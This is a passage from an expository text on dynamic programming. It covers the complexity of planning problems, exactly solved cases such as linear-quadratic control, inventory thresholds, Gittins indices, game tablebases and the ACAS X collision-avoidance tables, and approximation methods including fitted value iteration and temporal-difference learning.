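For problems given by variables and rules, the natural measure of size is the length of the description. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk reported in 1998 that exact planning is then *EXPTIME-complete*. EXPTIME is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in time at most 2 raised to some polynomial in the length of the input. Complete means that planning is in this class and that every problem in the class can be translated into a planning problem in polynomial time. Planning is in the class because a computer can write out all the states and solve the resulting linear program within that time.

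Chess on a board of arbitrary size, which is itself EXPTIME-complete, shows why planning can be this hard. A planning problem can represent the game with a few variables for each square, rules for the moves, and variables that count the moves and eventually end the game. White is the decision maker, and Black chooses legal moves at random. Because Black might make any legal reply, White can win with probability 1 only if he can force a win. An exact planner could therefore decide whether White has a forced win.

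A long horizon can have the same effect even when the states are listed. Writing down a horizon of a billion stages takes 10 digits, or 30 in binary, but backward induction needs a billion steps. If chance plays no part, repeated doubling covers that many stages in about 30 steps. Balaji and colleagues proved in 2019 that when chance does play a part, finding an optimal policy for a horizon written in binary is EXPTIME-complete, so no comparable shortcut exists. This answered a question that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had left open in 1987.

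### Hidden states

When the decision maker cannot see the state, his belief about it can replace the history of observations, but there may be as many different beliefs as histories. With two possible observations at each stage, there are more than a billion possible histories after 30 stages.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the problem is *PSPACE-complete* when the horizon is no longer than the number of states. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A small game illustrates the idea of the proof. A referee secretly picks one of two conditions with equal probability: "at least one of x and y is true" or "at least one of x and y is false". The player sets y, then a coin toss sets x, and the player receives a penalty of 1 if the referee's condition fails.

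A player who knew the condition would always satisfy it, by making y true for the first condition and false for the second. A player who does not know the condition fails to satisfy it with probability 1/4, whichever value he gives y. If the coin toss comes first and the player sees x, he can satisfy both conditions by giving y the opposite value.

With more variables and conditions, the player can avoid all cost exactly when a logical formula that alternates between "for every x" and "there is a y" is true. Deciding whether such a formula is true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. The game has few states, since a state records only the stage, the condition the referee picked and whether it has been satisfied yet. The problem is hard because one set of choices must work for every condition the referee may have picked.

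### Which of these results are certain

EXPTIME-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, because the time hierarchy theorem proves that some problems in EXPTIME take more than polynomial time. Nobody has proved the same for PSPACE. If P equalled PSPACE, which most researchers consider very unlikely, hidden-state problems with a short horizon would have a polynomial-time algorithm.

| Problem | What the input lists | Complexity | Polynomial-time algorithm |
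|---|---|---|---|
| visible states, discounted | every state | P-complete | exists |
| visible states, horizon written in binary | every state | EXPTIME-complete | impossible |
| visible states, described by rules | variables and rules | EXPTIME-complete | impossible |
| hidden states, short horizon | every state | PSPACE-complete | impossible unless P = PSPACE |
| two decision makers with separate observations, short horizon | every state | NEXP-complete | impossible |

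In the last row, two decision makers, such as two robots that cannot communicate, share the same costs but each sees only part of what happens. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time, and it includes all of EXPTIME. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that if states are hidden and there is no discounting and no limit on the number of stages, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability.

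The strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming of November 2026 does not change these results, because 40 machines still have 2⁴⁰ states. A quantum computer would not remove the exponential growth either. For problems whose states are listed, the number of queries it needs to learn the costs and transitions grows at least with the square root of the number of states times the number of actions. Six variables with 100 levels each require at least about a million queries, and each further variable multiplies this bound by 10 instead of 100.

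## Large problems that have been solved exactly

An exact solution gives the cost-to-go of every state. In some problems, a short formula gives J* for infinitely many states at once, without a table. In others, which have no such formula, people have computed a table with an entry for each state, in one case for more than 400 trillion chess positions.

### Linear dynamics and quadratic costs

Suppose a building owner wants to keep a room at a set temperature. The state x is how many degrees the room is above that temperature, and the action u is the change made by heating or cooling. The next state is x + u + w, where w is a random disturbance with mean 0 and variance σ². Each stage adds a penalty of x² for discomfort and u² for energy use, with no discounting and no terminal penalty.

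Suppose the cost-to-go with n − 1 stages left has the form px² + m, where p and m are numbers. The recursion is then

Jₙ(x) = min over u of [x² + u² + expected p(x + u + w)²] + m.

Because w averages 0, the expected value of (x + u + w)² is (x + u)² + σ². The noise therefore adds pσ² whatever the owner does. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u + p(x + u) = 0, so the best action is

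u = −[p/(1 + p)] x,

and putting this back into the recursion gives

Jₙ(x) = [1 + p/(1 + p)] x² + pσ² + m.

The cost-to-go is quadratic again. With no stages left it is 0, which is quadratic with p = 0, so by induction it is quadratic at every stage. Finding the best policy only requires replacing p by 1 + p/(1 + p) once per stage. Starting from p = 0, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615, approaching 1.618. With a long horizon, the owner should remove 61.8% of the error at every stage.

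The owner follows the same policy as if w were always 0, although the noise adds about 1.618σ² to the cost of each stage in the long run.

With n variables, such as the temperatures of n rooms that share walls, p becomes a symmetric n × n matrix P. If the next state is Ax + Bu + w and a stage costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where ᵀ means the transpose, the recursion is

Pₙ = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA,

with P standing for Pₙ₋₁ on the right. Engineers call this the Riccati recursion. If there are no more action variables than state variables, each stage takes on the order of n³ operations. For six variables, P contains 21 different numbers, while a grid with 100 levels for each variable has 10¹² points. For 1,000 variables, P contains about 500,000 numbers, and a stage takes a few billion operations.

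Hidden states add little difficulty here, though they make general problems much harder. If the owner has only noisy thermometer readings and all the noise is Gaussian, the Kalman filter gives the mean and covariance of his belief about the state. Applying the same rule as before to the mean gives the best action.

This simplicity depends on the exact form of the problem. If the heater can change the temperature by at most one degree per stage, the cost-to-go is no longer a single quadratic. Even without noise, it consists of several quadratic pieces, and their number can become enormous when there are many variables and stages.

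### Thresholds for ordering stock

Sometimes J* has no simple formula but the best policy has a simple form. An example is the s-and-S rule for inventories, which Scarf proved optimal in 1960. A shop pays a fixed charge K for each delivery and c for each item. If it has y items after the delivery, its expected cost of storage and shortages in that period is L(y), a convex (bowl-shaped) function. Customers wait for items that are out of stock, so the stock can be negative. Let

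G(y) = cy + L(y) + γ × expected Jₙ₋₁(y − demand).

A shop with x items pays G(x) − cx if it orders nothing, and K + G(y) − cx if it orders up to y. Let S be the stock level at which G is lowest. A shop with less than S should order up to S if G(x) is more than K + G(S). For example, if K = 20 and G(S) = 50, it should order only when G(x) is above 70.

If deliveries have no fixed charge, G is convex at every stage, and whenever the shop has less than S, it orders enough to raise its stock to S. With a fixed charge, G is no longer convex at every stage. It may have several local minima, and it is no longer obvious that the stock levels at which the shop should order form a single range.

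Scarf found a weaker property, called *K-convexity*, that the recursion preserves. If a straight line through any two points on the function's graph is extended to the right, the graph may fall below the extension by at most K. The dips are then too shallow to justify a delivery charge, so there is a single level s below which the shop should order and above which it should not.

Computing s and S for each stage still requires the cost-to-go at each stock level, so the reduction in computation is modest when stock is the only state variable.

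The saving is larger when deliveries take, say, eight weeks. If customers wait when stock runs out, the state needs only one variable, the total of the stock and the outstanding orders, instead of a separate entry for every order still on its way. If customers go elsewhere, one variable is not enough, because the best order depends on when each outstanding delivery will arrive.

### An index for each project

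In the 1970s John Gittins found a way to split one very large problem into many small ones. In this problem, a decision maker has several projects and can work on only one at each stage. The chosen project yields a reward and may change state, while the others stay as they are. Twenty projects with 100 states each have 10⁴⁰ joint states.

Gittins proved that each project has an *index*, a number that depends only on that project's own state, and that it is optimal always to work on the project with the highest index. The decision maker therefore solves 20 problems with 100 states each. The index is the largest possible value of

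(expected discounted reward until stopping) / (expected discounted number of stages until stopping),

over all rules for when to stop working on the project, after at least one stage.

Suppose a project pays nothing at its first stage. With probability 0.3 it then succeeds and pays 10 at every later stage; otherwise it never pays. The best rule is to stop if it fails. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted reward is 0.3 × 90 = 27 and the expected discounted number of stages is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7, so the index is 27/3.7, or about 7.30.

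The decision maker should therefore try this project before a safe one that pays 7 at every stage, even though the risky project's later payments average only 3. The safe project alone is worth 70. Trying the risky one first is worth 0.9 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 70) = 71.1, because he can return to the safe project if it fails.

Richard Weber gave a short proof of the general result in 1992. In it, the decision maker must pay a fee for each stage of work. A project's fee starts at its index, which is the highest fee at which he can break even, and comes down only when the index falls below it. No policy can therefore have expected earnings greater than the fees it pays. The fees on each project never rise, and work on other projects does not affect them, so their discounted total is largest if he pays the highest fees first. He does this by always choosing the project with the highest index.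 This policy also breaks even, because it never abandons a project whose index is above its fee, so no other policy can earn more.

Bellman's ratio rule for the gold mines has the same form, since each mine's ratio depends only on the gold left in that mine. The argument fails if idle projects also change, as when unused machines rust. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1999 that the problem is then at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE.

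### Working backwards from checkmate

No comparable formula is known for chess, so an exact solution has to deal with individual positions. In a 1965 paper that Haworth (2020), in *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables*, reprints, Bellman wrote the optimality equation for the game. Let f(p) be 1 if White can force a win from position p, −1 if Black can, and 0 if the position is a draw. With White to move,

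f(p) = max over White's moves of min over Black's replies of f(the resulting position).

Bellman called his optimality equation computationally useless for the whole game of chess because of its "dimensionality barrier", but he proposed it for endings in which only kings and pawns remain. Pawn moves and captures can't be undone, so they divide the positions into groups within which only the kings move. Each group has at most 64² = 4,096 placements of the two kings. A computer can solve the groups one after another, starting with those from which the outcome is already known.

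Within a group, play can go round in circles, so there is no last stage to start from. Programs now use a method called *retrograde analysis*, which starts from the finished games:

1. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. Mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
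4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

This is backward induction, with the number of moves to checkmate as the number of stages left. The rule for draws matters because the equation alone does not determine their value. If two positions lead only to each other, any value satisfies the equation, just as many false costs did for the disused shed. Starting with a value of 0 for every unfinished game gives the right answer.

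Chessprogramming wiki's *Richard E. Bellman* credits the 1965 paper with founding this field. Thomas Ströhlein computed the first chess endgame tables in 1970.

### Chess with seven and eight pieces

In 2018 Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed a free set of tables for every chess ending with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. revoof reports in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* that there are 423,836,835,667,331 legal seven-piece positions and that the tables take up 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. The work took five months on two machines, one of which had 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory.

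A game is drawn if fifty moves by each player pass without a capture or a pawn move, so strictly the state should include a count of the moves since the last one. The tables avoid this by storing the distance to the next capture or pawn move, which a program can compare with the count. In one position, White needs 517 moves to force a winning capture, so the fifty-move rule would make it a draw.

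Eight pieces give about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions, roughly 90 times as many as seven pieces do. According to Kirill Kryukov's count, quoted in *Tablebase suggestion* (syzygy, 2026), the largest single combination of eight pieces has 87 trillion positions, a fifth as many as all the seven-piece combinations together. At 0.35 bits per position, a full set of eight-piece tables would need about 1,700 terabytes.

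Marc Bourzutschky has computed part of this set, and Lichess, a free chess site, made that part available in February 2026. Lichess' *Op1* explains that it covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can be promoted until a capture occurs. Only 120 of the 2,256 ways to place two pawns produce such a pair. Any capture leads to a seven-piece position, whose result is in existing tables, and any other move keeps the pair. A computer can therefore solve these positions without the other eight-piece tables.

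The partial set has about 5.0 × 10¹⁴ positions and takes up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes). It contains 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in games. Lichess wrote that full eight-piece tables were "not on the horizon".

### Solving a game from the start

Endgame tables give the result of every position they cover, which game researchers call a *strong* solution. A *weak* solution gives the result from the starting position and a strategy for each player that achieves it. An *ultra-weak* solution gives only the result.

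A weak solution can leave out most of the game's positions. A proof that White can at least draw needs only one good move for each position where White is to play, but it must cover every reply by Black. If each player always has ten moves, there are a million ways to play the next six half-moves, but the proof has to cover only a thousand of them. A second proof of the same kind shows that Black can also at least draw. *Alpha-beta search* also skips positions, by abandoning a move as soon as one reply shows that the move cannot change the result. It skips the most positions when it tries the best moves first.

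Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007, after beginning the project in 1989. They tabulated all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces by retrograde analysis. They then searched forwards from the opening until every line they needed reached the tables, which took about 10¹⁴ calculations. Perfect play leads to a draw. The solution came 42 years after Bellman's 1965 prediction that checkers would be "completely decidable" within ten years.

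In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) weakly solved Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions, without endgame tables. After ten moves, 2,958,551 different positions are possible, not counting symmetrical copies and positions in which the player to move has to pass. Edax, a strong Othello program, estimated the result of each. Takizawa then picked 2,587 of them whose estimated results, if correct, would prove that the game is a draw.

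To check those predictions, he reduced them to about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and searched these with a modified version of Edax, to the end of the game where necessary. The searches visited about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions and confirmed all 2,587 predictions. At the speed he reports, this would take one 3 GHz processor core about 1,300 years. He used the estimates only to choose what to search, so errors in them could make the search longer without invalidating the proof.

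The resulting player never loses from the starting position, but after an opponent's mistake it may accept a draw in a position it could win. A strong solution would also give the right move in such positions, but Takizawa considers one intractable for Othello.

| Game | Legal positions | Tabulated | Searched | Solved from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chess, seven pieces | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | all | none | every position |
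| chess, eight pieces | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ | none | every position in the partial set |
| checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | 3.9 × 10¹³ | about 10¹⁴ | the start |
| Othello | about 10²⁸ | results of 1.5 × 10⁹ searches | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | the start |
| chess, all pieces | about 5 × 10⁴⁴ | endings only | – | unsolved |
| Go, 19 × 19 board | 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ | – | – | unsolved |

John Tromp produced the last two counts, estimating the number for chess by random sampling and calculating the number for Go exactly in 2016. The Go count covers only the arrangement of stones. Under rules that forbid repeating any earlier position, the state must also include the history of the game.

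For both checkers and Othello, the number of positions searched was very roughly 10,000 times the square root of the total number of positions. At the same ratio, solving chess would mean searching about 10²⁶ positions, around 100 million times as many as Takizawa searched for Othello. Two games are weak evidence for such a rule, but Takizawa also thinks chess may need theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers. For Go, even the square root is about 10⁸⁵, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Programs that learn to play can beat the best human players at chess and Go, but they do not prove the result of perfect play.

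### Avoiding collisions between aircraft

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) issues an instruction to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It looks up the expected cost of each possible instruction in a table computed exactly by dynamic programming, whereas its predecessor, TCAS, uses rules that experts wrote and revised over decades.

Kochenderfer (2011) describes an early version with five state variables:

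| Variable | Range | Values on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| difference in altitude | −1,000 to 1,000 feet | 21 |
| own vertical speed | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute | 21 |
| other aircraft's vertical speed | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute | 21 |
| time to closest approach | 0 to 40 seconds | 41 |
| current instruction and time until the pilot responds | – | 23 |

Multiplying these gives 8.7 million states. The next state usually falls between grid points, so the model divides its probability among the surrounding points, giving more to the nearer ones. The time to closest approach falls by one second at each stage, so the computer can work backwards from 0. It filled a 263-megabyte table in less than a minute on one processor core.

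The penalty is 1 for a near collision, 0.01 for an alert, and another 0.01 for reversing an earlier instruction. Ignoring the smaller penalties, an alert is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of a near collision by at least about one percentage point. Kochenderfer chose these numbers somewhat arbitrarily, and later work adjusted them to balance safety against unnecessary alerts.

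Some of the resulting policy surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS. If the two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, the policy may wait until it is clearer which will end up higher, to avoid an instruction it would later have to reverse. The policy also gave no alert in the last five seconds, because the model unrealistically assumed that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond. Allowing for a chance of a faster response removes this gap.

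In a million simulated head-on encounters, the computed policy led to 3 near collisions and TCAS to 169, and the policy gave 31% fewer alerts. But these encounters came from the same model that Kochenderfer had used to compute the policy. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports a more realistic comparison that drew on radar data, in which a later version reduced the collision risk by 47% and alerts by 40% compared with TCAS. However, it gave 38% more alerts when aircraft approached parallel runways, which the model did not include. The table is optimal for the model and its grid, but its decisions may be poor where the model is wrong.

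Real sensors are also inaccurate, so the aircraft does not know its exact state. The system averages the costs in the table over the states the aircraft might be in and picks the instruction with the lowest average. This is an approximation because it assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after one second, and so ignores the value of any information an action would yield.

The version for large airliners, ACAS Xa, is now in use. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, standards bodies completed its specification in 2018, and the system was approved for European airspace in March 2025. The Air Current reports that after a fatal collision near Washington in January 2025, US accident investigators recommended for the first time that the aviation regulator require ACAS X.

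### Compressing the collision-avoidance table

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also tell an aircraft to turn. Its table for turns has seven state variables: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous instruction. The original table was hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers made it 180 times smaller by removing grid points where the costs changed smoothly. It still held 600 million numbers, one for each of five possible instructions in each of 120 million states, and needed more than 2 gigabytes. Older aircraft computers could hold about 120 megabytes.

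Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to reproduce the table. The ordinary method of minimising squared error gave accurate numbers but often changed which instruction came out best, because the best two were often nearly equal. They therefore gave a larger penalty to errors that made the best instruction look worse or another look better. The network then preserved 90–94% of the instructions to turn, up from 72–74%.

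It needed 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's size. Its typical error was 0.92, while the values in the table had a standard deviation of about 18. It chose a different instruction from the table in 2.02% of the states. It was also 50 times slower than a table lookup, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 smaller networks, each for one combination of previous instruction and time to loss of vertical separation. They compared the final version with an updated table in 10 million simulated encounters:

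| | Table | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| near collisions per million encounters | 147.2 | 145.1 |
| encounters with an alert | 67.1% | 65.1% |
| encounters with a reversed instruction | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| encounters in which an alert stopped too early and resumed | 9.7% | 8.0% |
| time per decision, relative to the table | 1 | 0.97 |

The difference in near collisions is about 21 in 10 million encounters, which could be due to chance, but the compression did no measurable harm to safety in these simulations. Its main drawback was more reversals. A compressed policy can match or beat the table because the table is exact only at its grid points. The original system used the value of the nearest grid point everywhere else, whereas the networks' outputs vary smoothly.

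Simulations cannot test every state, because the networks give an answer at infinitely many points between the grid points. Julian and colleagues suggest checking the networks with Reluplex, an algorithm that can prove, for example, that a network always gives an alert when another aircraft is within a certain distance. The networks do not reduce the work of solving the original problem, because dynamic programming had to fill in the whole table before anyone could train them.

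## Replacing the table of values with a fitted function

The neural networks for ACAS X were trained to reproduce a table that dynamic programming had already filled in. Most problems with many state variables have no such table, so a formula has to take its place from the start. The computer stores only the formula's adjustable numbers, called *weights*, and calculates a state's cost-to-go when needed.

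For six machines with 100 levels of wear each, a table has 10¹² entries. A quadratic formula in the six wear levels has only 28 weights: one for the constant, six for the linear terms, and 21 for the squares and products. It gives a cost for every combination of wear levels, including those never visited in any computation. But the owner can no longer set the cost of each state separately. Changing the weights to correct the cost of one state also changes the costs of others, and there may be no choice of weights that reproduces J*.

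### Bellman's approximations

Bellman was already looking for approximations in his 1953 RAND paper. In his example, a quantity x of some resource is divided between two uses at every stage. Each use gives a return and leaves a fixed fraction of what went into it for the next stage. One of his suggestions was to solve a simplified problem, whose best policy could serve as a first guess for the real one. If the returns are certain powers of the amount invested, the best policy is to put everything into one use when x is below a threshold and everything into the other when x is above it.

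He also computed some cases with S-shaped returns. The best total return varied smoothly with x, but the best division changed erratically. He thought, without having verified it, that a slowly varying division would probably return almost as much. This is encouraging for anyone fitting a formula, because a simple formula can approximate a smooth cost-to-go even when the optimal policy is irregular.

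The 1959 paper by Bellman and Dreyfus put a polynomial in place of the grid. Given the polynomial for n − 1 stages, the computer evaluates the right-hand side of the recursion at a few well-chosen points, and converts the results into the coefficients of the polynomial for n stages. It then needs to keep only those coefficients:

| State variables | Grid with 100 levels each | Polynomial of degree 5 | Polynomial of degree 10 |
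|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6 | 11 |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 56 | 286 |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 252 | 3,003 |

They tested the method on a control problem with one state variable. After six stages, the polynomial and grid values differed by at most 0.014 at the seven points compared, where the values ranged from 0 to 8.67. This was an easy test, since a grid also works well for one variable. The polynomial solves the memory problem, but the number of evaluation points can still grow exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable takes six values and every combination is evaluated, five variables need 7,776 points and ten need about 60 million.

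### Samuel's checkers program

Also in 1959, Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* compared a table with a formula in a program for the IBM 704. The table version saved positions from its games with their scores. It collected about 53,000 positions and played good openings, but Samuel estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many to improve its middle game significantly.

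The second version scored every position with a polynomial of 16 terms, which the program picked from a list of 38. The terms measured features such as mobility and control of the centre. After each move, the program compared the score of an earlier position with one it computed by looking several moves ahead from the current position. If looking ahead gave a higher score, the program gave more weight to terms that had raised the earlier score and less to those that had lowered it. Bellman's equation requires the same kind of agreement between the value of a state and the values of the states that follow it.

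Samuel kept the weight for the number of pieces fixed. If the program had been free to change every weight, it could have set them all to zero, and the scores would have agreed perfectly without measuring anything about the game. In dynamic programming, the stage costs prevent this.

Samuel also ran into instability. An early version compared new scores with ones saved before the latest correction to the weights, and the weights began to oscillate. He likened this to an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback loop. He later replaced the polynomial with "signature tables" in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*. He found the tables much superior, though the program still could not beat checkers masters.

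### Fitted value iteration

*Fitted value iteration* applies the Bellman operator to a sample of states and then fits a formula to the results:

1. Choose some *features*, which are numbers φ₁(s), φ₂(s), … that describe a state, and let Ĵ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … be the estimated cost-to-go. Start with any weights.
2. Pick a sample of states.
3. For each state in the sample, compute the target (TĴ)(s), using the formula for the cost-to-go of the next states.
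4. Find new weights that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the formula and the targets.
5. Return to step 3, with or without a new sample.

A neural network can replace the linear formula, in which case step 4 means training the network on the targets.

Suppose the only feature besides a constant is a machine's wear, and the targets at wear 0, 50 and 100 are 10, 14 and 21. The least-squares line is 9.5 + 0.11 × wear. It gives 9.5, 15 and 20.5 at the three sampled states, slightly off each target. It also gives 18.3 at wear 80, which was not in the sample.

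If the target at wear 100 were 27 instead of 21, the best line would be 8.5 + 0.17 × wear. The estimate for a new machine would then fall from 9.5 to 8.5, even though no target fell. This cannot happen in exact value iteration, because the Bellman operator T is monotone. Fitting can therefore destroy monotonicity, one of the two properties that the theory of T relies on.

If every fit comes within e of its target in every state, including those outside the sample, the errors settle at no more than e/(1 − γ), for the same reason as with a grid. However, least squares minimizes only the average squared error over the sample, and e may grow from round to round.

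### The loss from acting on an imperfect estimate

If Ĵ is within ε of J* in every state, the greedy policy for Ĵ can lose up to 2γε at every stage, as it can when value iteration stops early. Singh and Yee (1994) proved in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that the total loss from any starting state is therefore at most 2γε/(1 − γ), whatever caused the errors.

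The machine example attains this bound. The correct costs-to-go are 15.517 for a good machine and 18.966 for a worn one. Suppose the first estimate is 0.0575 too high and the second 0.0575 too low. Running a worn machine then appears to cost 2 + 0.9 × 18.908 = 19.017, and replacing it appears to cost 5 + 0.9 × 15.575, which is also 19.017. An owner who breaks the tie by running the machine will run it at every stage and pay 20 in total. This is 1.034 more than the optimum, which equals the bound of 2 × 0.9 × 0.0575/0.1 when the figures are not rounded.

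Errors of about 0.3% in the estimates raised the cost by 5.5%. Smaller errors would have done no harm, because replacement would still have looked better. The bound allows for the unusual case in which all the errors work in the worst direction at every stage. Its multiplier grows quickly with the discount factor, from 18 at γ = 0.9 to 198 at γ = 0.99.

*Upper bounds on policy loss* proves that the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ) when the fitted function gives a separate cost Q(s,a) for each action. The factor γ disappears because an error in Q affects the choice of action directly. The machine example attains this bound too. The true costs of running and replacing a worn machine differ by 0.103, so opposite errors of 0.052 are enough to make them look equal.

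Computing ε requires knowing J*, so Singh and Yee also give a bound in terms of δ, the largest difference between Ĵ and TĴ in any state. Since ε is at most δ/(1 − γ), the loss is at most 2γδ/(1 − γ)². A tighter bound is 2γδ/(1 − γ), because the optimal cost and the cost of the greedy policy are each within γδ/(1 − γ) of TĴ. In the machine example, δ is 0.109 and the two bounds are about 20 and 2, compared with a true loss of 1.034. In a large problem, the decision maker can compute the difference between Ĵ and TĴ only for a sample of states, so even δ is uncertain.

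Singh and Yee also warn that a policy with a small loss can still fail at its task. If a task gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal 50 stages away, that reward has a present value of only about 0.005 at γ = 0.9, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only that much.

### Temporal-difference learning

Fitted value iteration needs the transition probabilities to compute its targets. *Temporal-difference learning*, or TD, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1988, needs only the states and costs that occur while the decision maker follows a policy. It estimates the cost-to-go of that policy. Each time the process moves from s to s′ at a cost c, the program computes the temporal difference

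d = c + γĴ(s′) − Ĵ(s)

and adds αdφᵢ(s) to each weight wᵢ, where α is a small step size.

For example, suppose Ĵ = 9.5 + 11z, where z is wear on a scale from 0 to 1. A machine with z = 0.5 runs at a cost of 2 and reaches z = 0.6. The old estimate for z = 0.5 was 15. The observed cost plus the discounted estimate for the next state is 2 + 0.9 × 16.1 = 16.49, so d is 1.49. With α = 0.1, the constant rises by 0.149 and the weight on z by 0.0745, which raises the estimate for z = 0.5 to about 15.19. The update moves the estimate only part of the way to 16.49 because the next state was partly random.

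In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997), the main theorem is that TD with a linear formula converges with probability 1. The states must come from an actual run of the policy, no feature may be a combination of the others, and the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate. The limit satisfies the *projected Bellman equation*,

Ĵ = ΠTπĴ.

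Here Tπ is the Bellman operator with actions fixed by the policy. The projection Π replaces a function with the closest one that the formula can represent, where distance is the average squared difference, with each state weighted by the fraction of time the policy spends there.

The proof depends on these weights. If today's state is drawn according to the long-run fractions, so is tomorrow's. Averaging over the possible next states cannot increase the mean square of a function, so Tπ shrinks differences by at least the factor γ in this measure. The projection never increases them, by Pythagoras' theorem. Applying Tπ and then projecting is therefore a contraction, so the equation has exactly one solution.

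The solution need not be the best fit. Suppose the owner always replaces a worn machine, and the only feature is 0 for a good machine and 1 for a worn one. The formula then gives a good machine a cost of 0, whatever the weight. The best weight is 18.966, the exact cost of a worn machine. But TD settles at 5, because replacement costs 5 and leads to a good machine, whose estimated cost is 0. The error in the good machine's cost spreads to the worn machine's because TD uses current estimates in its targets, which is called *bootstrapping*.

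A version called TD(λ) uses a longer stretch of observed costs before it relies on an estimate. The version above has λ = 0, and with λ = 1 the targets contain no estimates at all. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that the error of the limit is at most

(1 − λγ)/(1 − γ)

times the error of the best fit. They also report a sharper factor, which V. Papavassiliou pointed out to them: (1 − λγ)/√((1 − γ)(1 + γ − 2λγ)).

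| λ | Factor at γ = 0.9 | Sharper factor | Factor at γ = 0.99 | Sharper factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.29 | 100 | 7.09 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.14 | 10.9 | 2.39 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the example with one feature, the error of TD(0) is 1.19 times that of the best fit. A larger λ gives a better limit, but the targets include more chance events, so the program usually needs more data.

This bound does not combine well with the one for greedy policies, because it limits an average error over the states that the policy visits, while the loss of a greedy policy depends on the largest error at any state. An owner who replaces every machine at wear 60 collects no data about wear 90, so he can only extrapolate his estimates there, but he would need good estimates to find out whether he should wait longer.

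### How fitting can diverge

Fitted value iteration can fail completely on a problem with two states, one feature and no costs. The feature is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so with weight w the estimated costs-to-go are w and 2w. Both states lead to the second. The true cost-to-go is 0 in both states, and w = 0 gives it exactly.

Since both states lead to the second, both targets are 2γw. The new weight w′ minimises

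(w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)²,

and setting the derivative to zero gives w′ = (6γ/5)w. If γ is above 5/6, the weight grows in every round. With γ = 0.9, it grows by 8%, so a starting weight of 1 becomes about 2,200 after 100 rounds.

The problem comes from the fit, not the Bellman operator. With w = 1 and γ = 0.9, the operator reduces the largest estimate from 2 to 1.8. But the formula cannot give both states the value 1.8, since its estimate for the second is always twice its estimate for the first. The best fit is 1.08 and 2.16. It overshoots the target in the second state to get closer to the target in the first, and the next round uses the second state's estimate to compute both targets.

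An exercise from MIT (2022) adds a probability ε that the process ends when it is in the second state. The multiplier becomes (6 − 4ε)γ/5, so with ε = 0.1 the weight still grows if γ is above 0.893.

How often each state appears in the sample also matters. If the first state makes up a fraction p of the sample, the multiplier is

2γ(2 − p)/(4 − 3p).

A decision maker following the process would spend almost all his time in the second state. With p = 0, the multiplier is γ and the weight shrinks to 0, as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's theorem would suggest. With γ = 0.9, the weight grows only if p is above one third. With γ = 0.99, it grows if p is above about 4%.

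In a well-known example that Leemon Baird published in 1995, five outer states all lead to one inner state, and there are again no costs. The estimate for outer state i is w₀ + 2wᵢ, and for the inner state it is 2w₀ + w₆. With seven weights for six states, the formula can represent any table of values. Yet if TD updates all six states equally often in small steps, the weights grow without limit when γ is above 14/15. Updates to the outer states raise the shared weight w₀. Each increase in w₀ raises the inner state's estimate by twice as much, which in turn raises the outer states' targets.

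On Baird's problem, fitted value iteration would converge, because a full least-squares fit would match all six targets exactly in each round. Baird's formula fails because small corrections to one state's value also change the values of other states. The cause is different in the two-state problem, where the formula cannot represent the targets.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* recounts that Sutton and Barto later named the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and *off-policy* data (data whose states do not come from the policy being evaluated) the "deadly triad". Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear formula, which they called somewhat contrived, for which TD diverges even with data from the policy itself, so the survey's claim that any two of the three are safe together is slightly too optimistic.

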